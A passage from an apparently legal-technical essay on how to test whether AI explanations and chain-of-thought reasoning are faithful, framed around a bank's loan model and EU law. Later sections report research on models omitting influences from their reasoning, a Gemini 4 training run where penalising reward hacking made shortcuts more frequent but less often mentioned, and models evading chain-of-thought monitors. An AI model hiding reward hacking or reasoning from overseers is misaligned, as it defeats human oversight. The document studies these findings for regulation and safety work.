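If loan officers correctly predict 60% of the model's decisions without explanations and 65% with them, the gain is 5 percentage points. The gain can also be negative. If the bank's rationales cite missed payments when its model actually relies on postcodes, officers who believe them will expect the model to approve an applicant with a clean record from a penalised district. They will be wrong more often than colleagues who read no rationale. The prediction test detects this if the test cases include such applicants.

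People can often predict a model's outputs without knowing how it works, so the test also needs to measure how accurately they predict without the explanation. If a model labels film reviews correctly 90% of the time, anyone who can follow a review will predict about 90% of its labels. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so that someone who always gave the true label would score only 50%.

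An explanation can also reveal the prediction people are asked to make. LIME, a popular attribution method that fits a simple linear model around one input, reports a predicted output with its list of features. People who see that report next to the input can copy the prediction. The statement "the model refused this application" would get a perfect score on such a test without explaining why the model refused it. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that used the same inputs for explaining and for testing. In their own forward test, people saw explanations only for examples that were not in the test.

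They also required people to make a prediction for every test item. If people can skip items, an explanation that covers only a few narrow cases can look excellent, because they will answer only when it applies.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) divides the two accuracies instead of subtracting them. Rises from 60% to 66% and from 80% to 88% both give a ratio of 1.10, although the gains are 6 and 8 points. As with sufficiency, a legal rule would have to specify the formula as well as name the score.

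### Early studies with people

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that either labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative or used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on new ones, then studied the same 16 with explanations added and repeated the predictions. The researchers collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests.

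Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found only two clear effects on how accurately people predicted the model, both of them improvements. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.25 points from an average of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. Showing people the most similar known case raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 18. Even a composite of several explanations had no clear effect. The study reported 20 such estimates, and chance alone would make about one in 20 look significant, so even the two improvements need some caution.

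An accurate explanation can fail to help someone predict a model's output. In one test item, a model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor, an explanation method that looks for conditions sufficient to produce an output, gave the single word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the model's label for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed other words. The explanation covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it gave them no information about the new version.

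The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system produced its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. A regulator therefore could not replace the prediction test with a satisfaction survey.

Hase and Bansal had the same people predict the same items twice, first without explanations and then with them. Colin and colleagues argue that this order lets practice inflate the measured gain from explanations, so they assigned different people to each condition. They recruited 1,150 participants online, about 30 per condition, and tested six attribution methods, which mark the important parts of an image. A control group saw maps that marked whatever was visually striking in the image and contained no information about the model. The maps appeared only during training, so they couldn't reveal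 the answers.

| Classification task | Accuracy with no explanation | Ratio for the uninformative map | Ratios for the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 56–66% | 0.95 | 1.06–1.34 |
| Species of leaf | 70–79% | 1.02 | 1.05–1.13 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59–62% | 0.94 | 0.90–1.00 |

The husky classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass, and people predicted it much better after seeing a few maps that marked the background. On the ImageNet task, where the model had misclassified half the photographs, none of the methods helped. A method that helps people predict one model may therefore not help with another, so a regulator could not approve a method once and assume it would work everywhere.

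Colin and colleagues also compared their results with faithfulness scores of the kind deletion tests produce. None of those scores predicted when an attribution would help people. A company with an excellent deletion score would need separate evidence that its explanations were useful.

### Good predictions and missed mistakes

An explanation may help people predict a model better and still not serve the law's purpose. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's arithmetic and some saw only its output. The simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Another version used eight features. All the versions gave practically the same predictions,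 so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with about 250 people in each group, those who saw the two-feature arithmetic were much better at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the full arithmetic for eight features did worst, which fits the Court of Justice's view in *Dun & Bradstreet* that a complex formula is not an intelligible explanation.

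But the people who could predict the model best did not use it any better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. People who could see the arithmetic corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result.

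Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details had distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment they added a note that pointed out unusual apartments but didn't explain the model any better, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

This is a serious problem for using simulatability to measure compliance with Article 13 of the AI Act, because loan officers can't use a model's outputs properly unless they notice when it is badly wrong. An explanation could help officers predict the model more accurately and still make them worse at noticing those errors. A regulator who cares whether officers catch errors should test that directly, by including known mistakes among the cases and counting how many the officers catch.

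### Language models explaining themselves

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested the explanations language models write for their own answers. In the human study, 28 participants saw a yes/no question and the answer given by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They then predicted the model's answer to a related follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it.

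Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, only about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly predicted that it would also call police officers' work dangerous. For a refused applicant, an explanation that raises confidence but not accuracy could be worse than no explanation, since she might decide not to contest a decision she has misunderstood.

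The gain also depended on the type of follow-up question. It was 6 points when the researchers added background facts to the original question, but −2 points when they used follow-ups written by GPT-3.5, an older model. Two honest testers using different questions could therefore disagree about whether an explanation helps.

Hong and Roth repeated the test with two language models as judges. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, which already predicted fairly well without them. Unlike the people, these judges could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often when given an explanation. Still, the same kind of explanation appeared to raise accuracy by 2, 15 or 30 points depending on who was predicting.

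### How many predictions a test needs

Most of these studies were too small to measure gains of a few points. Suppose a regulator wants to detect a rise from 60% to 65%, using separate groups with and without explanations. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of finding the real one, known as 80% power. The number of independent predictions needed in each group is:

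n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35] / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets represent the random variation in the two groups. The difference to be detected is squared in the denominator, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. Detecting the 2-point rise in Hong and Roth's human study would take about 9,200 predictions per group.

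These figures assume that every prediction is independent. In practice each person makes several, and someone who has misunderstood the model will probably get many of them wrong. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of predictions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With 20 predictions each and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs 144 people making about 2,870 predictions in total, instead of the 74 people it would need if the predictions were independent.

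Having the same people predict with and without explanations removes some of this variation, but it brings back the practice effect. The choice of test cases also matters. If all 288 people judge the same 20 loan applications, the result may be precise for those applications but not hold for the bank's other customers.

Such a test would not be very expensive to run with online participants. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $1.40 for a session of five to eight minutes, and at that rate 288 people would cost about $400. Loan officers would cost far more, and a small lender may not employ 288 of them.

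Checking whether a gain meets a legal minimum takes more predictions than detecting that there is a gain. With 1,470 independent predictions per group, the 95% margin of error on the gain is about 3.5 points. If the law required a gain of 5 points, a company whose true gain was exactly 5 could easily measure 2 or 8. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 18,000 predictions per group.

### Whose predictions the law should count

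Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues observe that a regulator asking why someone was denied a loan may need a different approach from a manager or a data scientist. The people the law protects may also need a different approach. The choice of who predicts the model in a test should therefore depend on the legal duty the explanation must meet.

The GDPR right and Article 86 of the AI Act are for the affected person, so the test should use people like the bank's applicants, including those who find official letters difficult. Counterfactual simulation suits them because an applicant gets an explanation of one decision, without 16 worked examples to study first, and wants to know what would change it. Hase and Bansal chose students with technical training because some of their explanations relied on conditional probabilities, and they still excluded two participants who failed a screening test.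 A company that tested only such people could pass with explanations that most borrowers would not understand.

For Article 13, the person asked to predict the model should be the operator who works with its output, such as a loan officer. Officers see many cases and can learn patterns in the model's outputs, so forward simulation is more realistic for them. Experts are the natural readers of an Annex IV file, and if an expert can't predict the system after reading it, the description of the system's "general logic" is probably inadequate. But an expert's success would not show that an applicant could also predict the system.

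Even after a regulator decides whose predictions count, a test based on improvement can penalize a model that people already predict well. Suppose one bank uses a short scoring table that its officers know, and they predict 95% of its decisions without further explanation. An explanation could then add at most 5 percentage points. Another bank's officers go from 60% to 70% with explanations of an opaque model. A rule requiring a gain of 8 percentage points would fail the first bank and pass the second, whose officers understand their model much less well. A rule based on final accuracy would avoid this, but it would give companies credit for cases that anyone could guess. A regulator would need to look at both the gain and the final accuracy, and would probably have to exclude the easy cases first.

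### The case for using language models instead

A language model can make thousands of predictions overnight, without fatigue or memory of earlier tests. Developers could rerun the test whenever they changed a system, and a small company could afford it. Researchers could also compare many explanation methods under the same conditions, which is impractical with people.

Antonin Poché and colleagues developed this approach in *ConSim* (2025). It evaluates concept-based explanations, which translate activity inside a network into ideas people recognise, such as "dentistry" or "sport". A language model reads examples of another model's outputs, with explanations, and then predicts the other model's outputs on new texts. ConSim ranked explanation methods consistently across datasets, models and simulators. By contrast, Picard and colleagues found that changing the baseline value in deletion tests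 could reorder the methods.

There is also evidence that language models can do some of the checking. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write news summaries or medical suggestions, whose exact wording nobody could predict. The study broke each explanation into separate points and checked whether the expected points appeared in the model's output on a new input. About 80 to 90% appeared for news summaries, but only 50 to 60% for medical suggestions.

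People and GPT-4 Turbo both carried out these checks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement on the news task was 0.35 to 0.71 between pairs of people and 0.48 to 0.71 between GPT-4 Turbo and each person. On the medical task, it was 0.73 to 0.76 between people and 0.54 to 0.74 between GPT-4 Turbo and people. However, GPT-4 Turbo correctly divided only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% for news. Checking whether a point appears in a text is also easier than predicting a decision from an explanation, so good results on these checks don't establish that a model can replace people in predicting decisions.

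In Hong and Roth's human study, participants made predictions, and the language-model judge gave the same yes/no answer as they did only about 60% of the time. Random guessing would match their answers about half the time.

### A simulator that ignores the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated ConSim's experiments and found two serious faults. They broadly reproduced the original ranking of methods, then extended the tests to attributions and written rationales. The models being explained classified texts, for example short biographies by occupation or comments by emotion.

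The researchers first gave the simulator only the task description and the category names, without explanations or examples of the other model's outputs. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The other model had got half of the test cases wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true category would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the other model's mistakes, even if it matches all of its correct answers. The simulator seems to have done the sorting task itself and made many of the same mistakes.

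Explanations added little to this. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, concept explanations and attributions gave statistically significant gains, but these were small compared with the variation between experiments. Two other simulators produced similar results, but a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern.

An example from the biographies suggests that the simulator made little use of the explanations. The task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described the concept for "dentist" with words like "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D.", "Professor" and "Faculty", and presented them as evidence against the category. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Scores generally fell when Poché and colleagues explicitly instructed the simulator to imitate the other model instead of just classifying the text.

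Explanations made the clearest difference on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could rely less on its own judgement. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that simulators mostly solve the task directly, though they note that it doesn't prove the explanations go unused.

ConSim had already hidden the category names to try to prevent this shortcut. The simulator had to predict "Class_0" or "Class_1", and could learn what these meant only from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a baseline explanation that deliberately gave only the category name. For a biography that the model had assigned to "surgeon", the only concept was "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the model decides, but it lets the simulator work out what Class_0 stands for. The baseline beat every method they tested.

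Hiding the category names in the explanations as well would not solve the problem, because synonyms and related words could still reveal them. Even a concept chosen in good faith, such as "teeth, dentistry", helps the simulator decode the label, so a high score in the anonymised test may reflect unintended leakage.

### Reasoning that predicts the wrong model

Written reasoning can also make a model much easier to predict, for similar reasons. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how a language model would answer the second of two questions about the same passage, using 1,204 pairs of questions. Step-by-step reasoning about the first question increased exact matches by 18 to 24 points, depending on the model that wrote it. Quoting the most important sentence, as chosen by an attribution method, added 10 to 17 points. Short justifications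 written after the answer added 3 to 4 points, and quoting the most important word or word fragment added almost nothing.

The researchers then gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama itself, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. So about three-quarters of the apparent gain had little to do with Llama in particular. The reasoning helped the simulator understand the passage, which makes any competent model's answers easier to predict.

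Another model's explanation is therefore a useful control. If a bank's rationales help people predict a rival's model almost as well as they help people predict the bank's own, they mostly describe what makes a good borrower. They may be informative but are weak evidence of what the bank's model "actually applied", which is the legal question after *Dun & Bradstreet*.

The two studies by Hong and Roth also differ on which explanations work best. In the first, justifications written after the answer helped language-model judges slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did. In the second, step-by-step reasoning helped several times more. Both results could be right, because the studies used different questions, models and judges, but a regulator couldn't use them to recommend one format for every system.

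### Explanations that help weak simulators and hurt strong ones

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026) that the choice of simulator can determine whether an explanation appears to help or to mislead. They built an automated system that looks for surprising behaviour in language models and investigates it by changing the prompt. In one case, the input names "max" and "min" misled a model about the range of a short computer function called randomNum. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

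Each experiment produces a claim that the researchers can check by rerunning the model, such as "renaming these inputs would change the answer". They used the findings from such investigations to train two models to explain their own behaviour. Then they asked five simulators, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to judge claims from investigations left out of the training. Each simulator read the original conversation with or without the model's explanation.

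Before training, the models' explanations did not help any of the simulators. After training, the explanations improved the weakest simulators' predictions but made the strongest simulators' predictions worse. The trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation, so they had more accuracy to lose from a wrong explanation, and less to gain from a useful one, than weak simulators did.

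Karvonen and colleagues note that, in a study led by Harry Mayne, self-explanations did help predict models that classify structured tables of data. Loan applications look more like those tables than like long conversations, so explanations of credit decisions may do better. But a company that could choose its own simulator might still turn a negative result positive by picking a weaker one.

### Repairs

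Poché and colleagues make five recommendations. Testers should include more cases the model gets wrong, because in those cases its answers differ from the obvious ones. They should include a baseline that leaks the labels, so that they notice if an uninformative explanation scores highest. They should use several simulators, report each one's results separately and favour the better models. They should repeat the test enough times to get stable estimates, and report the size of the gain as well as its statistical significance. Finally, they should choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from prior knowledge.

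An inspector could adapt most of this to the loan model. She could look for applicants whose outcome a simulator predicts wrongly when it has no explanation, such as people with good records whom the model refuses. She would use these cases instead of the model's mistakes, which may take years to come to light. If the bank's explanations are useful, they should improve the simulator's predictions most in these cases. She could also use explanations from another bank's model as a control.

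Choosing the simulator would remain difficult. Poché and colleagues used models with at most about 15 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning first, so their results may not carry over to the much larger models now available. A stronger simulator might follow an explanation more closely, but its greater knowledge of credit could also let it predict more decisions without one. If the regulator named one fixed model, different testers could get comparable results, but the model's maker might withdraw it, and companies could learn to write explanations that suit it. If the regulator allowed newer models, an explanation could pass one year and fail the next without any change to the bank's system.

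## Tests of a language model's written reasoning

Many of the strongest language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. If a bank's model does this, every refused loan comes with a few paragraphs of reasoning about the application. A regulator might want to score this text because the bank gets it without extra work, a loan officer can read it without training, and, unlike a justification written afterwards, it may have helped to produce the answer.

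Few outsiders can read the original text. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) describes the work of Bronson Schoen, who reads model reasoning for the safety organisation Apollo Research. Ordinary users mostly don't see or notice this text, and Schoen got access through Apollo's work with OpenAI. Some of it was hard to understand. The models used words such as "marinade", "vantage" and "illusions" far more often than is normal in English, and Schoen estimates that only about a third of these uses came close to the dictionary meaning. A supervisory authority could probably demand the text, as it can demand trade secrets after *Dun & Bradstreet*, but it might still need an expert to read it.

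### Cutting the reasoning short

An alteration test checks whether the reasoning makes any difference to the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. The tester lets the model reason and answer as usual. She then cuts the reasoning off partway, inserts a mistake, or replaces the text with filler, and has the model answer again from the altered version. Over many questions:

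Alteration rate = answers that change ÷ questions tested

Suppose the bank's model writes that an applicant has missed three payments, that her debts are high, and that the bank should refuse her. The tester changes "three" to "no" in the reasoning but leaves the application form unchanged. If the model now approves the loan, its answer depended on that sentence. If it still refuses, the sentence may have had no effect on the answer, or the model may have taken the correct number from the form. Using the form to correct the error would be desirable, but it lowers the score.

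An easy question also lowers the score, because a model that can answer without writing anything down will give the same answer whatever the tester does to its text, even if the text describes the calculation correctly. This problem is growing. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest that earlier models could solve this way. Judging a loan application is presumably much easier, so a strong model might score close to zero at a bank however accurate its written reasoning was.

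The test can also give a high score to misleading reasoning. For example, an applicant's postcode might lead the model to write an unusually harsh paragraph about her missed payments, which then leads it to refuse her. Altering the paragraph would change the answer, so the reasoning would score highly, but nobody reading it would learn that the postcode mattered.

Martin Tutek and colleagues devised a version that alters the model instead of the text. They retrain the model to forget one step of its reasoning, then check whether its answer changes when it responds without writing out any reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the rule as counting a whole piece of reasoning as faithful if forgetting any one step changes the answer. This rule favours longer reasoning. If each step had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer,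 reasoning with five steps would count as faithful 41% of the time, and reasoning with twenty steps 88% of the time.

### Planting a hint

A hint test checks for influences on a model's answer that are missing from its written reasoning. In an early version published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to questions and found that these features rarely appeared in the models' reasoning, even when they changed the answer.

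Zaman and Srivastava's procedure is typical. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer. She picks one of the other options at random, say B, adds the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and asks again. She keeps only the questions on which the model switches to B. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the new reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the professor.

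Hint rate = switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

This test is attractive because the tester introduced one real cause of the answer herself and so knows what it is. In a deletion test, she has no known cause to check an attribution against.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with freely available weights, acknowledged the hint 39% of the time, according to Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). Zaman and Srivastava got lower rates with three small models. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint for at least 80% of the switched answers.

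A hint such as a professor's opinion is an artificial influence, and Karvonen and colleagues criticise hint tests as narrow because the tester plants one known cue and looks for one expected change. They also found that reasoning in ordinary use sometimes left out what had driven the model's behaviour, so the problem isn't confined to planted hints. For a more natural test, an inspector at the bank could change the postcode on real applications, keep those where the decision changes, and count how often the reasoning mentions the address. She would still need to suspect beforehand that the postcode affects decisions.

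### What the rate divides by

The choice of denominator can change the score a lot. Suppose a tester adds hints to 1,000 questions. The model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 80 of those. On another 150 questions, the reasoning mentions the professor but the model keeps its original answer. Because the model's answers vary between attempts, 50 of the 200 switches would have happened without the hint, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in none of those 50.

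| What the tester reports | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Switches that acknowledge the hint | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| The same, leaving out the 50 chance switches | 80 / 150 | 53% |
| All questions on which the reasoning mentions the hint | 230 / 1,000 | 23% |
| All questions without an unacknowledged switch | 880 / 1,000 | 88% |

A company could truthfully describe the same model as 40% or 88% honest about hints. The usual score, which divides by all switches, also doesn't reflect how often a model follows hints. A model that switches on 20 questions and never acknowledges it scores 0%, while one that switches on 500 and acknowledges it on 400 scores 80%. Yet the higher-scoring model leaves 100 people with the wrong reasons, compared with 20 for the other.

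### How much depends on the judge

Young gave three judges the same 10,276 switched answers from 12 models with freely available weights. The first, a list of 38 text patterns such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. The second used the same patterns, plus a panel of three language models to check whatever the patterns missed, and found one in 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, found one in 69.7%. Sampling error can't explain the 13-point gap between the second and third judges, since the margin of error on each figure is less than one point.

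The judges disagreed mostly about what counts as acknowledging a hint. In a typical case, a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The patterns detect the mention and pass the text. Claude usually failed such text because it presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Claude's reading seems more accurate, since the model gave a different answer before it saw the hint. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, the panel method passed 97.3% of cases and Claude passed 53.9%. In 883 cases only the panel method passed the text, and in 2 only Claude did.

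| Model | Switches to the hinted answer | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 37.1% | 39.7% |

If the law required 80%, seven of the twelve models would pass with the panel method, three with Claude, and only two with both. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first on one measure and seventh on the other.

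Young's figures also show that the denominator matters in practice. Seed-1.6-Flash scores lowest under Claude's judgments, and Qwen3.5-27B scores far better. But Qwen followed more than twice as many hints on the same questions, and by the same judgments it left more of them unacknowledged, about 415 compared with about 369 for Seed.

None of these judges has been checked against a firm standard. Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), checked the panel method against Claude rather than against labels written by people. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge, a small OpenAI model, with labels they wrote by hand, and the two agreed 80% of the time. If such a judge mislabeled acknowledged and unacknowledged hints at the same rate, a model that acknowledged every hint would score only 80%.

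A regulator could at least make the results comparable by specifying the judge and its instructions. Judging is inexpensive, since Young paid $48.99 for Claude's verdicts on all 10,276 cases. The instructions would have to settle whether mentioning a factor is enough. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to the main grounds for a decision, which suggests that a mention is not enough. If an applicant was refused because of her postcode, a letter that mentions the postcode in passing but attributes the refusal to her debts does not give her the main ground.

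### Whether leaving something out makes the reasoning false

Researchers disagree about whether written reasoning counts as an explanation. Fazl Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is useful for communication but that nobody should rely on it alone, and they called for checks against what happens inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava reply that hint tests have made written reasoning look less faithful than it is. They argue that a network's computation is spread over so many parts that any account of it in sentences has to leave things out, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

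As evidence, they took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots, as in an alteration test. The answer then changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so some of the failed reasoning had affected the answer. They also traced how hints affected answers and found that part of the effect passed through the written reasoning even when it never mentioned the hint. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to dwell on the facts that favour B.

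This is a reasonable argument against calling such text pure invention, but it does less to help a refused applicant. In the case of the postcode and the harsh paragraph, the written reasoning did contribute to the refusal, but it left out what the applicant needed to know.

Their other experiment gave the models more chances. They sampled the reasoning many times for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k attempts acknowledged the hint:

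Faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of attempts that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledged the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With the professor hint, Google's small Gemma model reached almost 0.9 at 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model had omitted the hint only for brevity. But a model that acknowledged the hint only 13% of the time on each question would also reach about 0.9 in 16 attempts, and a bank sends only one letter. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in the question's metadata or in marks beside the answer. Such hints are closer to the influences a regulator would worry about, since people have less reason to look for them.

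For legal purposes, it may not matter much whether researchers call written reasoning unfaithful or incomplete. Written reasoning is an explanation in the ordinary sense, and the issue is whether it is a good one. An explanation that omits a decisive factor, such as the hint that changed the answer in a hint test, fails to describe the principles "actually applied".

### Training the reasoning to be more open

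Developers can raise these scores by training for them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used a simulatability test as a training method, rewarding models for reasoning that let a second model predict their answers to changed questions. When a question contained a hint, the second model had to predict what the first would answer without it. If the reasoning misled the second model, the first rewrote that reasoning to state that the hint had influenced it, and was then trained on the rewritten version. Hase and Potts used six kinds of hint for training and six others for testing.

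They also corrected a flaw in the ordinary hint rate, which counts missed acknowledgements but not false ones. A model that credited a hint in every answer would score 100%. Hase and Potts combined two shares:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers correctly identified × share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified)

A model that credits a hint every time now scores zero, because a reader of its reasoning would correctly identify none of the answers that the hint didn't influence. If the reader correctly identified 80% of the influenced answers and 50% of the others, the score would be √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. A legal version of the hint test would need a similar scoring rule, or companies could pass by adding a standard disclaimer to every output.

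Training raised this score by 35 points, but it raised the accuracy of predictions on ordinary follow-up questions, without planted hints, by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to hints that argued against an option instead of for one. So a model can become much better at the hint test while its reasoning becomes only slightly more informative in general. Before training, larger models did no better than smaller ones, which suggests that regulators can't assume the problem will disappear as models grow.

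### The Gemini 4 training run

Hase and Potts trained models to write more about what influenced them. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's training accidentally pushed a model the other way, because a penalty for reward hacking was also affecting its written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a good grade in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

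Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

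Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise applies directly to that number. The model would then have taken about 11 shortcuts without mentioning them at the start and about 46 of 126 at the end, roughly four times as many. An inspector who only counted mentions would have reported that cheating had fallen by more than half.

This was one small run with one comparison, and it concerned programming-style shortcuts, not loans, but a legal penalty might have a similar effect. If a law fined the bank whenever its model's reasoning cited a postcode, the bank would have a strong reason to train the model against writing such sentences. The model could respond by ignoring postcodes or by no longer mentioning them. Google's figures suggest that a model can stop mentioning a behaviour even while the behaviour gets worse. The bank could cause this without intending to, as Google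 did.

A fine for failing a hint test would instead push developers towards more disclosure, but Zaman and Srivastava warn that rewarding models for mentioning hints would encourage developers to train for that rather than for accurate reasoning in general. It is safer to base the penalty on the model's decision. If the inspector changes the postcode, reruns the model and gets a different result, she has evidence that doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

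### Imperfect text as evidence

A model's written reasoning can still be useful to an inspector. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that monitoring this reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method of oversight does, and recommend using it alongside those methods. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a monitor with access to the reasoning could catch far more reward hacking than one with access only to actions and outputs. The monitor could be a weaker model than the one it monitored.

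Whether incomplete reasoning is useful depends on what the reader needs from it. Suppose a bank's model relies on postcodes, but they appear in its written reasoning in only 40% of the refusals where they mattered. An applicant refused because of their postcode will probably get the wrong reasons. But an inspector who reads ten of those refusals has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one mention of postcodes, if the omissions are independent. From one mention, she knows which field to change when she reruns the model. The calculation fails if the model omits postcodes systematically, so reasoning that never mentions them is only very weak evidence that the model doesn't use them.

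Even this use may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write, and concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through this text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's tests that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's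 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual written sequence.

Legal scholars have begun to object to this trend. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't give up the ability to scrutinise their systems to make them more capable. A law based on this view would protect the model's written reasoning, for example by requiring a company to keep the original text and disclose any training that rewarded or penalised it. An inspector can check both without deciding how faithful the reasoning is.

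## Circuit scores: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

An inspector who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can look inside the network for the circuit that produces a behaviour, such as marking applicants down for missed payments. Researchers find circuits by experimenting on the network, so their findings don't depend on what the model writes about itself. But they may leave out parts that matter or include parts that don't, so they have devised scores to detect both mistakes.

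### Isolating a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and giving the other. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

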